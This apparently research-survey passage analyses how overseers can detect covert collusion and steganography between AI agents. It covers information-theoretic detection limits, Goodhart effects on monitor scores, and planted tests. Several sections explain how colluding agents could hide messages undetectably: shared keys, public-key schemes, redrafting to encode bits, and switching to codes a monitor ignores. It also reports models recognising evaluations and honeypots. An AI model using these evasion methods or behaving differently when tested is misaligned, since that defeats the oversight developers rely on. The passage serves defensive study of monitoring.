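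Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if the loss isn't bowl-shaped, however weakly the senders respond. In one example, the loss is εβθφ, where θ is the new setting and φ is the setting that produced the current data, both between −1 and 1. If the last setting was 1, the loss is lowest at −1, and after a move to −1 it is lowest at 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever. A setting of zero would stay unchanged, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

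Large neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, because their loss is not bowl-shaped in their parameters and can have many good settings separated by regions of higher loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, confirms that the guarantee disappears if any one of the three assumptions fails, but does not claim that retraining must then diverge. Networks may still converge in practice.

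Different assumptions can restore the guarantee. Most losses used to train neural networks are convex in the network's predictions, even if they are not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses this fact to prove convergence, but the proof requires a stronger limit on how the data responds to the model.

That limit is hard to reconcile with colluding agents. In the coverage example, hidden collusion is more rewarding than honesty when the detection rate is 44% and less rewarding when it is 46%. Agents that always choose the better option would change their behaviour completely between those two rates, so no modest value of ε could describe them. Behaviour changes more gradually in real training, which makes the limit easier to meet, although Schulz and colleagues' hidden-reasoning runs show that sudden jumps are possible.

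Convergence would not guarantee a good result either. A stable overseer is the best one for the messages that senders produce in response to it. A different overseer might lead them to collude less, but retraining won't necessarily find it if each round only optimizes the overseer for the latest messages. In the theory, the overseer with the lowest loss after the senders have reacted is a separate solution and need not be the stable one.

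### Language models that train with their checkers

Language-model researchers have borrowed alternating training to make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier and repeated the process.

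Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time to check the solutions got better at judging the helpful prover's work, because its honest solutions had become clearer. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, because its false solutions had become more convincing even though the verifier had improved. An overseer's developers could deliberately give a sender the sneaky role to produce difficult training examples, but this would also make the sender better at deceiving.

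More recent work trains the checker alongside the model so that the model cannot exploit a fixed scoring system. *Cooper* (2025), by Hong, Yan and colleagues, keeps updating the reward model, which scores the answers, during reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from examples that simple rules identify as definitely correct. The paper reports less reward hacking and slightly better accuracy. *RL Tango* (2025), by Zha, Gao and colleagues, alternates between training a model that solves problems and training a verifier that examines its reasoning. The verifier's reward depends on whether it judges the final answer correctly.

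All three methods rely on knowing the right answer. If the verifier accepts a false solution, the developers can catch the mistake with the answer key and use the solution as a training example. An overseer looking for collusion usually has no such key. When it misses a hidden message, nobody finds out, and if the developers label every approved message as honest, the next version of the overseer will be trained to approve hidden messages of that kind. The monitor's log from the Sol games, for instance, would have given an overseer no examples of collusion to learn from.

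Developers could get labels by planting secrets, as Dineen and colleagues did, and then train the overseer on the messages that conveyed them. That would work in a laboratory, but the overseer would learn only the codes that agents invent for planted secrets, and agents might behave differently in real work.

### Colluding agents against an overseer that learns

No published study appears to have trained an overseer in turns with colluding language-model senders. A few come close to one part of it.

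Mathew and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, with and without changing the models' parameters, to teach senders to communicate secretly under oversight and paraphrasing. Neither oversight nor paraphrasing reliably prevented this. In one test on algebra problems, single-bit messages optimised against paraphrasers still got through more than 90% of the time. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which describes that work as its closest adaptive comparison, keeps both attacks and defences fixed. It tests what happens when senders can switch between a known set of hiding methods, so it can show the value of having alternatives but not how senders would discover new ones.

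*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) comes closest in design. The proposed experiments put colluding agents in three settings: an auction, a review process and a software project. The detector combines evidence including the wording and timing of messages and the agents' use of tools. An attacking program repeatedly modifies the agents' code and keeps the version the detector rates least suspicious among those that still carry enough information. The attacking program has access to the detector's design but not to the honest examples used to set its alarm threshold.

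The detector stays the same from round to round and only the code changes, although Ghanem describes this as co-evolution. The experiment would therefore measure how quickly a sender can learn to evade a fixed overseer. It has no results yet, and Ghanem states that all the numbers in the results tables are placeholders, including those that show detection getting worse as the senders adapt. The design includes two measures that would be useful in a real co-training study: the detector's average performance over all the rounds, and the number of rounds until its advantage over guessing has halved.

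Another possibility is to give the overseer evidence that does not come from the messages alone. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, tests whether a receiver reacts to the exact wording of a message. The overseer rewrites the message without changing its meaning and replays the receiver's decision. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the receiver's model that has the public history but no private instructions or memory. The score is

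Δ = PL(partner) − PL(outsider),

where PL is the average change in an agent's choices when the message is reworded. An agent that responds only to the meaning should act the same way after the rewrite. A partner that relies on a code in the wording should not.

Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some of the games, one seller used the first letter of its message to tell another whether to hold or lower its price. The score was 0.59 when the sellers used only the code, and close to zero in every condition without a code. A monitor that read the signaling seller's messages found nothing in any of the 50 games. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten games in which nobody was colluding.

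A test like this could supply some of the labels that a co-trained overseer lacks, because it can identify a successful code that looks innocent to every reader. However, Denamganaï assumes that the colluders do not know about the test or adapt to it. If training penalised a high score, the sender could hide information in its choice of topic instead of its wording. A rewrite that preserves the meaning would then preserve the secret too, so the score would be zero even though the collusion continued.

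## What no detector can catch, however well trained

A detector that only reads messages can rely only on the differences between innocent messages and messages that hide something. If those differences are small, even a detector with unlimited training and computing power will make many mistakes.

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hidden channel by the size of these differences. Let P₀(m) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message m, and P₁(m) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy between the two, which is another name for KL divergence:

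D = Σ_m P₀(m) · ln(P₀(m) / P₁(m)).

D is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

### The floor under a detector's errors

A detector that either flags or passes each message amounts to a set A of messages to flag. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A), so

P_fa + P_md = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

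The best detector flags the messages that a hiding sender is more likely to write than an innocent one, which makes the difference in brackets as large as possible. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance, or TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that TV is at most √(D/2). For every detector, therefore,

P_fa + P_md ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

Anwar and colleagues use the same inequality with the two distributions swapped, and the floor holds either way. The floor depends only on the messages, so training can bring a detector closer to it but never below it.

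If D is 0.01 for a single message, the two error rates add up to at least 0.93, compared with 1 for guessing. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) gives a more detailed relation between the two rates, which implies that an overseer with no false alarms misses at least e^(−D) of the hidden messages, or 99% here. If the overseer accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent messages, it can catch at most about 3% of hidden ones.

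The floor also limits how much a penalty can deter collusion. If the overseer scores messages from 0 to 1, the average score for hidden messages can exceed the average for honest ones by at most TV, which is 0.07 here. In the earlier invented example, hidden collusion earns 0.4 more task reward than honesty, so even with the best possible detector, the penalty weight would have to be above 5.6 for honesty to earn more total reward.

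### Judging many messages together

The divergences of independent messages add up, so an overseer can do much better by judging a batch as a whole. With D = 0.01 per message, the limits are as follows:

| Messages pooled | Total D | Floor on the sum of the error rates | Batches missed if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.93 | at least 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | at least 90% |
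| 100 | 1 | 0.29 | at least 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | at least 14% |

A floor of zero means only that this formula no longer rules anything out. The last column shows that a detector still can't be perfect at that point. Real overseers may do much worse than these limits, because they have to learn the differences.

The overseer also has to know which messages belong together. If it mixes one colluding pair's messages with those of many honest pairs, it dilutes the evidence. It judges the batch as a whole, and only after the agents have sent every message in it. In the security simulation, each message could give away the complete answer for its round, so a verdict after 100 rounds would be too late to protect most of the secrets. A late verdict could still be useful in training, where developers can penalize the whole batch.

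### The square-root law

A sender can respond to pooling by hiding something in only a small share of its messages. Suppose honest agents begin their reports with either of two stock phrases, using the first with probability p. A colluding sender picks a share β of the reports, known to the receiver, and uses the first phrase in those with probability q. Filler derives the total divergence over n reports in a model of this kind, which for small β is approximately

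D ≈ n · β² · (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

D grows in proportion to n and to β². To keep D constant as n increases, the sender has to shrink β in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of reports it can use, βn, grows only in proportion to √n.

With the invented values p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, a sender that wants to keep the total D at 0.01 faces these limits:

| Reports sent | Reports that can hide something | Share |
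|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 71 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 707 | 0.07% |

Each of these reports carries at most about one bit. If the sender kept using 7% of its reports, an overseer could catch it by counting how often the first phrase appears. After a million reports, both of the overseer's error rates would be below 2%.

The security researcher Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of hiding might fall towards zero as the warden saw more material. Andrew Ker later proved the square-root law for messages spread over many independent covers, and Filler extended it to the elements of a single cover, such as neighbouring pixels that depend on one another. In tests on photographs, the largest payload that left a detector's error at 10% grew as the size of the image to the power 0.53, and for an error of 25% the power was 0.54, both close to the 0.5 that the law predicts.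 A sender that also encodes information in its choice of which elements to change can gain a factor of about log n, where n is the number of elements in the cover, but the payload still grows more slowly than the cover.

If colluding agents leak two bits in every round and their code leaves any statistical trace, an overseer that has a good model of honest messages and pools data from enough rounds should eventually find that trace. To stay hidden, the agents would have to leak less and less often.

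The law is harder to apply to the words within a message. Filler's proof assumes that the sender changes each element of the cover independently, whereas a language model chooses each word based on the ones before it. The law also assumes that the traces stay equally strong, so agents that learned to leave fainter traces over time could send more hidden information than the law allows.

### Perfect security

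When D is zero, pooling messages doesn't help a detector. Its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 1 whether it has one message or a million, and the hidden payload can grow in proportion to the number of messages. A sender can hide at most as much information this way as the entropy of the innocent messages, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

A hidden message can be undetectable because an innocent sender already makes random choices, as when a program draws each token from a language model's probabilities. Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so it can in principle replace the random numbers behind those choices without changing the distribution of the text. The sender and receiver need a shared secret, exact knowledge of the distribution of innocent messages, and control over the random draw. Trained agents have each of these only in part.

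#### A shared secret

Whether colluding agents need a key depends on what the overseer knows. Suppose an honest sender picks at random from four equivalent sentences, and a colluding sender uses a different one for each of four equally likely secrets. Each sentence appears a quarter of the time in both cases, so D is zero for an overseer that sees only the messages, even though the agents use no cryptography. An overseer that also knows the secrets would soon notice that the same sentence always goes with the same secret. To prevent this, the agents would need a key that unpredictably changes which sentence stands for which secret from round to round.

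Copies of one model share their parameters, but the developers have those too. The agents in the security simulation used their history as a key, which works only as long as the overseer doesn't have it. Public-key methods don't require agents to agree on a secret in advance, because the receiver can publish one key and keep another private. These methods protect against observers with limited computing power. Backes and Cachin show in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* that any scheme meeting their security definitions is also a secure public-key encryption system. Agents are unlikely to improvise such a scheme in ordinary prose, but an agent that can run code could use existing software.

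#### Knowledge of the distribution

Nobody has an exact probability distribution for photographs, and Filler reports that every steganography system built for real digital images up to 2011 was imperfect. Text from a language model is different because the model supplies the probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists four published methods that leave those probabilities unchanged at every step.

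In the usual set-up, the sender and receiver must share a model, a prompt and a key. Even then, the receiver may divide the text into tokens differently from the sender and recover the wrong message. According to Yan and colleagues, no method yet leaves the text's distribution unchanged, guarantees correct decoding and needs little computation.

These methods are separate programs that run a model and read its probabilities. An agent can't normally read its own probabilities as numbers. It could run such a program on a second, freely available model, but the messages would have that model's style, and an overseer familiar with the agent's own writing might notice the change.

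#### Control over the draw

The developer's software usually picks each token at random from the network's probabilities, so the network can pass on a secret only by making those probabilities depend on the secret. An overseer with access to the network could run a copy of the sender with a different secret and compare the probabilities. If the message should not depend on the secret, as in the security simulation, any difference would be evidence of a leak. In most work, however, messages are supposed to depend on what the sender knows, so a difference alone would not be evidence of a leak.

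A slower method requires neither the draw nor exact probabilities. A sender can write innocent drafts until one happens to encode the right value under a rule shared with the receiver. Filler points out that this becomes impractical for large payloads because the number of drafts grows exponentially. Two bits, however, take only four drafts on average.

Training against an overseer would probably leave D small but above zero. As D shrinks, the largest possible difference between the overseer's scores for hidden and honest messages shrinks too, so the agents have less to gain from hiding better. But the example with four sentences shows that it isn't safe to rely on D staying above zero, since a simple code can bring it to zero by accident when the overseer doesn't know the secrets.

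### Measuring what the receiver gains

A message with D = 0 can still change what its receiver does, and an overseer can test for that. Cachin's measure is also hard to apply to language models because it requires a distribution of innocent messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect innocent reasoning for comparison, one must already know which reasoning is innocent. Their steganographic gap avoids this by comparing two readers, the receiver and the sentinel.

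Let X be what the readers know about the task, Y the right answer and Z the message, and let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve. The information that the reader can use is

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

An encrypted message may contain a lot of information in Shannon's sense, but I is zero for a reader that can't decrypt it. The plain gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap used earlier for the Sol games.

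Cachin's measure, D, is closely related to the normalised gap. Suppose the task is to say whether a message hides anything, half of the messages do, and the receiver can always tell. The receiver's accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1, so I_rec = 1/2, while the best possible sentinel's accuracy rises by TV/2. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV, which is also the lowest possible sum of a detector's two error rates. When D = 0.01, the gap is at least 0.93.

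The gap between the two readers is more useful with other tasks, such as guessing which connection is malicious, because the receiver's success can reveal a message that no reader could have flagged. This works only if the overseer can replay the message to both readers and safely observe their decisions, and if the message takes effect during the test.

### What the gap picked up

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure with a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The receiver saw a model's reasoning in plain text, while the sentinel saw a copy with some words enciphered. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. A weaker sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered, because the reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver.

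The result also depended on the task. The cipher doesn't change digits, and when the numbers were written as digits, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero. Some of the texts also contained remarks, inserted by the researchers, in which the model appeared to know that it was being evaluated. The gap for detecting those remarks rose sharply as more words were enciphered.

In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning written in a substitution cipher. The model wrote programs containing a backdoor, and the readers had to use the enciphered reasoning to find the input that triggers the backdoor. The gap grew with more training. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because they shared tendencies with the model that wrote the text. An overseer's similarity to the agents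 may therefore matter as much as its general ability.

In the broadest test, summaries of loan applications secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. The researchers trained a receiver on each of six codes, and it made the right decision every time. The sentinel had learned from ordinary summaries, where the financial details alone allow about 70% accuracy.

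| What carried the code | Sentinel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 48% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 66% |
| The word "employment" or "job" | 73% |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% |
| Whether the summary invents extra risk categories | 52% |
| Favourable or unfavourable readings of the same facts | 72% |

The gap was positive for every code, including the last two, which survived paraphrasing because the meaning itself carried the information. But the first figure overstates how much the code hid, because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of those summaries. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it rewrote them in its own words before answering. Even honest messages can therefore look steganographic if the sentinel is badly prepared.

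Rewriting did not help with the invented risk categories. Those summaries contained false information that only the receiver knew to ignore, so they both hid something from the sentinel and misled it.

Researchers planted all these codes and trained the receivers to use them. In practice, the receiver would be one of the agents under suspicion, and it might perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look odd. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel, and the overseer can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

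### Hidden messages that pass every test

Anwar and colleagues also prove that the gap doesn't detect hidden information that has no bearing on the task, such as a watermark identifying the company that produced a text. This is often an advantage, since a watermark isn't collusion, but an overseer that chooses the wrong task will miss a real secret for the same reason.

A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the secret is one bit, and the sender combines it with a second, random bit so that neither the combination nor the second bit reveals anything alone. If the second bit is missing from the test, even the receiver can't use the message, and the gap is zero. The gap becomes positive once the receiver has the second bit. For an agent with access to the web, the missing piece could be anything the testers failed to reproduce.

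Adding more tests helps, but for any finite set of tests, there is a hidden message that shows no gap on any of them and a positive gap on some other task. Such a message must be irrelevant to every test, so overseers can protect specific secrets by testing for them directly. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tests based on concrete threats.

### What the limits mean for co-training

A co-trained overseer can learn to recognize new codes until its error rate nears the lowest any detector could achieve. After that, it can improve only by pooling more messages or finding other evidence. The senders can make hidden messages more like innocent ones or send fewer of them. Even if the two sides reach an equilibrium, some hidden messages may still get through.

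Better detection can therefore push the rate of hidden communication towards zero, but the total amount communicated can keep growing. How much this matters depends on the length of the message the agents need to send. In the example with stock phrases, an elaborate plan of 100,000 bits would take about 20 billion reports, while a two-bit secret would take only about ten.

These limits apply to overseers that only read. A paraphraser can destroy hidden information even when D is zero, although the Sol agents recovered part of their channel when they learned under rewriting. An active overseer can also restrict what the agents can say. If they must choose from four approved sentences, the choice can carry at most two bits, however well they hide the code. If only one sentence is approved, the wording carries nothing, and the agents would have to use something else, such as the timing of the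 message. The restriction also prevents honest agents from reporting anything the approved sentences don't cover.

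## How the overseer's score stops measuring collusion

Developers who train agents against an overseer usually judge progress by how often it flags an episode (one attempt at a task, including all the messages the agents exchange). Before training, the flags may track collusion fairly well. Goodhart's law predicts that they will track it less well afterwards, because training changes the agents in whatever way reduces flags, and stopping collusion is only one way to do that.

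The numbers below are invented and assume that the overseer never raises a false alarm.

| Per 1,000 episodes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with collusion | 500 | 450 |
| Episodes the overseer flags | 400 | 20 |
| Collusion it misses | 100 | 430 |
| Share of collusion it catches | 80% | 4.4% |

Flags fall from 40% of episodes to 2%, while collusion falls by only a tenth. Undetected collusion more than quadruples, even though the developers' dashboard makes training look successful.

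More generally, the share of episodes that the overseer flags is

F = c · r + (1 − c) · a,

where c is the share of episodes with collusion, r the share of that collusion the overseer catches and a the rate of false alarms among honest episodes. The dashboard shows only F. It falls if c falls, which is what the developers want, but it also falls if r or a does. If r had stayed at 80% in the example, flags in 2% of episodes would have meant collusion in 2.5%. The developers therefore need separate measurements of r and a, and new ones after each stretch of training, because training can change both.

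### Features the overseer ignores

Suppose the agents in the example had two codes at the start. They used code A in 400 episodes, and the overseer caught it every time. They used code B in another 100, and the overseer never caught it, because code B relies on a feature the overseer ignores, such as the order of items in a list. Training therefore penalises only code A. By the end of training, the agents use code A in 20 episodes and code B in 430.

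The overseer catches each code as well as it did before, but its overall catch rate fell because the agents changed which code they use. A developer who re-ran the original test messages would still get 80% and might conclude that the overseer works as well as ever. Skaf and colleagues' models changed codes in much the same way, on a small scale, when they swapped one multiplication sign for another to get past a word filter.

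### Retraining on caught cases

The developers could retrain the overseer on the agents' latest messages, but they would need to know which of those messages hide something. In ordinary logs, the only known cases are the ones the overseer has already caught. If the developers label flagged episodes as collusion and all the others as honest, the next overseer learns to estimate

P(flagged | m) = P(collusion | m) · P(caught | m, collusion)

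for each message m. The last factor is zero for code B. According to the labels, then, the right score for a message in code B is zero, even if every such message is collusive. More data doesn't help, and a more capable overseer just learns the wrong answer more precisely.

This is selection bias, because the old overseer's abilities determine which cases enter the training data. The bias gets worse as the senders adapt. Collusion occurs in 100 of the 600 episodes labelled honest (17%) before training, and in 430 of 980 (44%) afterwards. Human reviewers who checked every flagged episode could remove false alarms from the data, but they wouldn't catch the misses, because those episodes were never flagged.

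Developers can avoid this problem by examining some episodes at random, whether or not the overseer flagged them. Twenty unflagged episodes from the end of training would include about nine with collusion. But people who only read the messages may be no better than the overseer at spotting code B, so they would need other evidence.

### Losing older codes

The photograph experiments suggested that an overseer retrained only on the latest messages can lose the ability to catch older codes, and its score on the current senders won't reveal the loss.

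Developers can check for this by running each new version of the overseer on stored messages from all earlier rounds. That takes storage and computing time but no new labels, provided they labelled the old messages correctly.

### Honest agents that write differently

False alarms also penalize honest agents, so they learn to write in ways that avoid them. In another invented set of 1,000 episodes, 900 are honest and 100 involve collusion. The overseer flags 10% of the honest episodes and half of the collusive ones, for a total of 140 flags. Training then teaches the honest agents a blander style, and the false alarm rate drops to 1%. The overseer now raises 59 flags, 58% fewer, although the amount of collusion and the share it catches haven't changed.

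This is partly an improvement, since 85% of the flags are now correct, up from 36%. But the honest agents may have made their messages bland by leaving out odd details, doubts or warnings that resembled disclosures. If colluding agents copy the new style, the overseer also has less evidence to judge them by. And if the developers retrain the overseer with the bland messages as its only examples of honesty, it may start to flag agents that write frankly.

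### The over-optimisation curve

Developers of language models met the same problem earlier in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to get a high score from the reward model, but that score is a proxy for what people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing for a reward model's score goes wrong. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They could then compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage of training against the proxy.

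The proxy's score kept rising as training went on. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1). The curve is back at its starting level when d = e · d*, which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting model, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. A developer who watched only the proxy would see no sign of either point.

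Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. That fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that a strong penalty kept models honest, if the penalty stopped them before they learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

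The same curve appears when developers skip the reward model and train directly on preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers. Developers who use an overseer's verdicts to choose training examples may therefore face the same problem, even if they never use its score as a reward.

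Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to more than one form of Goodhart's law. A proxy makes random errors, so answers with high scores are partly good and partly lucky. If true quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, the real gain is the gain in score multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the proxy's errors vary as much as quality does, half of the gain in its score is real. Such random errors slow progress but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores well after extra words have stopped helping.

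They also describe an adversarial form, in which the model manipulates the proxy. They did not expect their models to be capable of this, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that are. Senders that learn to evade an overseer come closer to this form, even if they don't intend to deceive.

### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new labels and training a new proxy between rounds. With k rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance, the gold score becomes

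R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

This moves the peak k times further out. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add. It can hold only up to some number of rounds, and the loss from random errors stays the same.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the proxy over four rounds. In each round, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter language model wrote new answers, a gold model compared them, and a new proxy was trained on the comparisons. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero. With refreshed proxies, the gold score stayed positive as long as the language model was reset to its original parameters at the start of each round.

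Proxies trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than proxies trained on only the latest ones. Averaging the scores of every round's proxy brought no significant gain when the proxies were small. With larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well by the fourth round as training a proxy on all the comparisons. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

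Language models that continued from the previous round, rather than restarting from their original parameters, struggled to recover from early over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues also found that the average proxy and gold scores could move closer together while the spread of those scores still differed, especially after heavy optimisation. The averages can therefore be close even when the proxy is failing on the answers that training favours most.

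Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a proxy can bear, given the number of comparisons behind it. In their simplified model, the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. When p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, this threshold is 7.6 nats. Making M ten times larger raises the threshold only to 9.9 nats.

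The predicted growth with M closely matched the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The limit applies however the developers use the comparisons, provided they know nothing else about which answers are good. The figures in nats do not show how much KL divergence reinforcement learning can use, because Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more than picking the best of several answers to get the same improvement.

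### What carries over to collusion

An overseer, too, is trained to approximate a judgement that nobody can make on every message, so its score can keep improving after collusion has started to get worse. More labels, a larger overseer and fresh data should delay this. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest keeping the data from every round and restarting the agents from a version that has not yet learned a code, though the agents would then lose any legitimate skills they had gained since that version.

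Correct labels are much harder to obtain. In Wolf and colleagues' work, the gold model's verdict on every new answer was correct by definition, even when the answer exploited the proxy. An overseer's developers have no such model, so their effective M is the number of independently confirmed cases, which may be very small.

An over-optimised answer is often visibly bad, for instance far too long, and a person who reads a few may notice, whereas a message that has evaded an overseer looks fine.

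Colluding agents also have an incentive that was missing from the reward-model experiments, where the proxy's mistakes were the only reason to produce a bad answer. Their task reward itself rewards collusion, so training pushes them towards collusion the overseer misses, even when they already have a low score. An overseer's score might therefore fail sooner than these curves suggest, but the experiments did not involve collusion and can't show how much sooner.

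### An overseer kept out of training

Developers can reserve one overseer for measurement and never train on its verdicts. Suppose this overseer flags 15% of episodes at the end of the invented training run, when the training overseer flags 2%. The difference would be strong evidence that the agents had adapted to the training overseer. If both flagged 2%, the developers would learn less, because the two might share blind spots. When Wong and colleagues' models learned to evade one judge, three judges not used in the training also lost much of their accuracy. A held-out overseer is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the receiver's actions, than if it is just a different model reading the same text.

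The developers also have to avoid selecting for its approval. If they train ten versions of the agents and release the one it flags least, they have optimised against it a little. Gao and colleagues measure the pressure from picking the best of n samples as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

By this measure, picking the best of ten versions of the agents applies 1.4 nats of selection pressure, and picking the best of a hundred applies 3.6. A full training run applies far more, but these small amounts add up if the developers adjust their methods after every bad result.

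Holding an overseer back from training can weaken oversight during training, even when nobody misuses the overseer. If it is the best one available, the agents train against a weaker one, and Wong and colleagues found that weaker judges let through more misbehaviour.

### Outcome tests and planted cases

An outcome test, such as the summary swap in the security simulation or the steganographic gap, checks whether the secret influenced the receiver, regardless of how the message looks. Anwar and colleagues argue for such tests, reasoning that agents hide messages for a purpose, so the effect must eventually appear in what the receiver does.

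An outcome test on a random sample of episodes estimates c directly. If the test made no mistakes, it would find collusion in about 45 of 100 random episodes from the end of the invented run, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 55%. That would be enough to show that a dashboard flagging 2% of episodes far understates collusion.

Each test needs extra runs of the receiver, with its memory restored to the right point, and works only for secrets the developers think to test for. If they include the result in the agents' reward, it becomes another measure for training to optimise.

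Developers can test the overseer itself with planted messages that hide a known secret. The share it catches is an estimate of r, and the earlier formula then gives

c = (F − a) / (r − a).

With F at 2%, r at 4.4% and no false alarms, the estimate of c is correct at 45%. But when r is low, small errors in r change c a lot. If the overseer catches four of 100 planted messages, r could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, so collusion could occur in anywhere from 20% to 100% of episodes. With 1,000 planted messages, the range for c narrows to between 34% and 61%.

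The planted messages must also resemble the agents' current ones. If the developers planted the original mixture of codes, the overseer would catch 80% of the planted messages, and the developers would estimate collusion at 2.5%.

They can also plant an opportunity by giving the agents a secret and a reason to leak it, but the agents may notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one security test, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how a honeypot was built. The honeypot was a vulnerable service that the model had no permission to attack. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for deception and sabotage. Astra expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour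 in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. An agent that leaks secrets only when it sees no sign of a test would pass every planted case it recognised.

### Whether the verdict should count towards the reward

The simplest way to keep an overseer's score useful as a measure of collusion is to leave it out of the agents' reward. The objection is that agents then have no reason to stop colluding, so a developer who measures collusion but leaves the incentive in place will keep finding it. Penalties can work, as they did with Cundy and Gleave's more accurate lie detectors and Wong and colleagues' stricter judge.

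On the other side, an overseer that plays no part in training may still work in deployment. Suppose that the developers in the first example leave the verdict out of the reward and later block every message the overseer flags. Collusion gets through in 10% of episodes, compared with 43% if they had trained on the verdict. In general, training on the verdict reduces the collusion that gets through only if

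c₁ · (1 − r₁) < c₀ · (1 − r₀),

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the values before and after. With the catch rate down to 4.4%, collusion would have had to fall from 50% of episodes to below about 10.5% for training on the verdict to be worthwhile.

But the developers who didn't train on the overseer's verdict have to block 40% of all episodes, which could make the agents useless. Agents that keep learning in deployment, as the Sol agents did from their histories, might also find the overseer's blind spots. Keeping the verdict out of training is most attractive when collusion is already rare, or when the developers can use what they measure to remove its cause, for example by changing how they divide rewards.

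The argument for restraint is strongest for a model's private reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may reveal things that training discourages in a model's outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor with access to the chain of thought caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better than one given only actions and outputs. Developers risk losing that advantage if they penalise the reasoning too.

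Messages between agents are outputs, though, and developers can hardly reward an agent for a message that openly leaks a secret. They could penalise open leaks and forbidden actions in training, but use the monitor that reads the agents' private reasoning only for measurement. That would leave them at least one source of evidence that training had not directly optimised.

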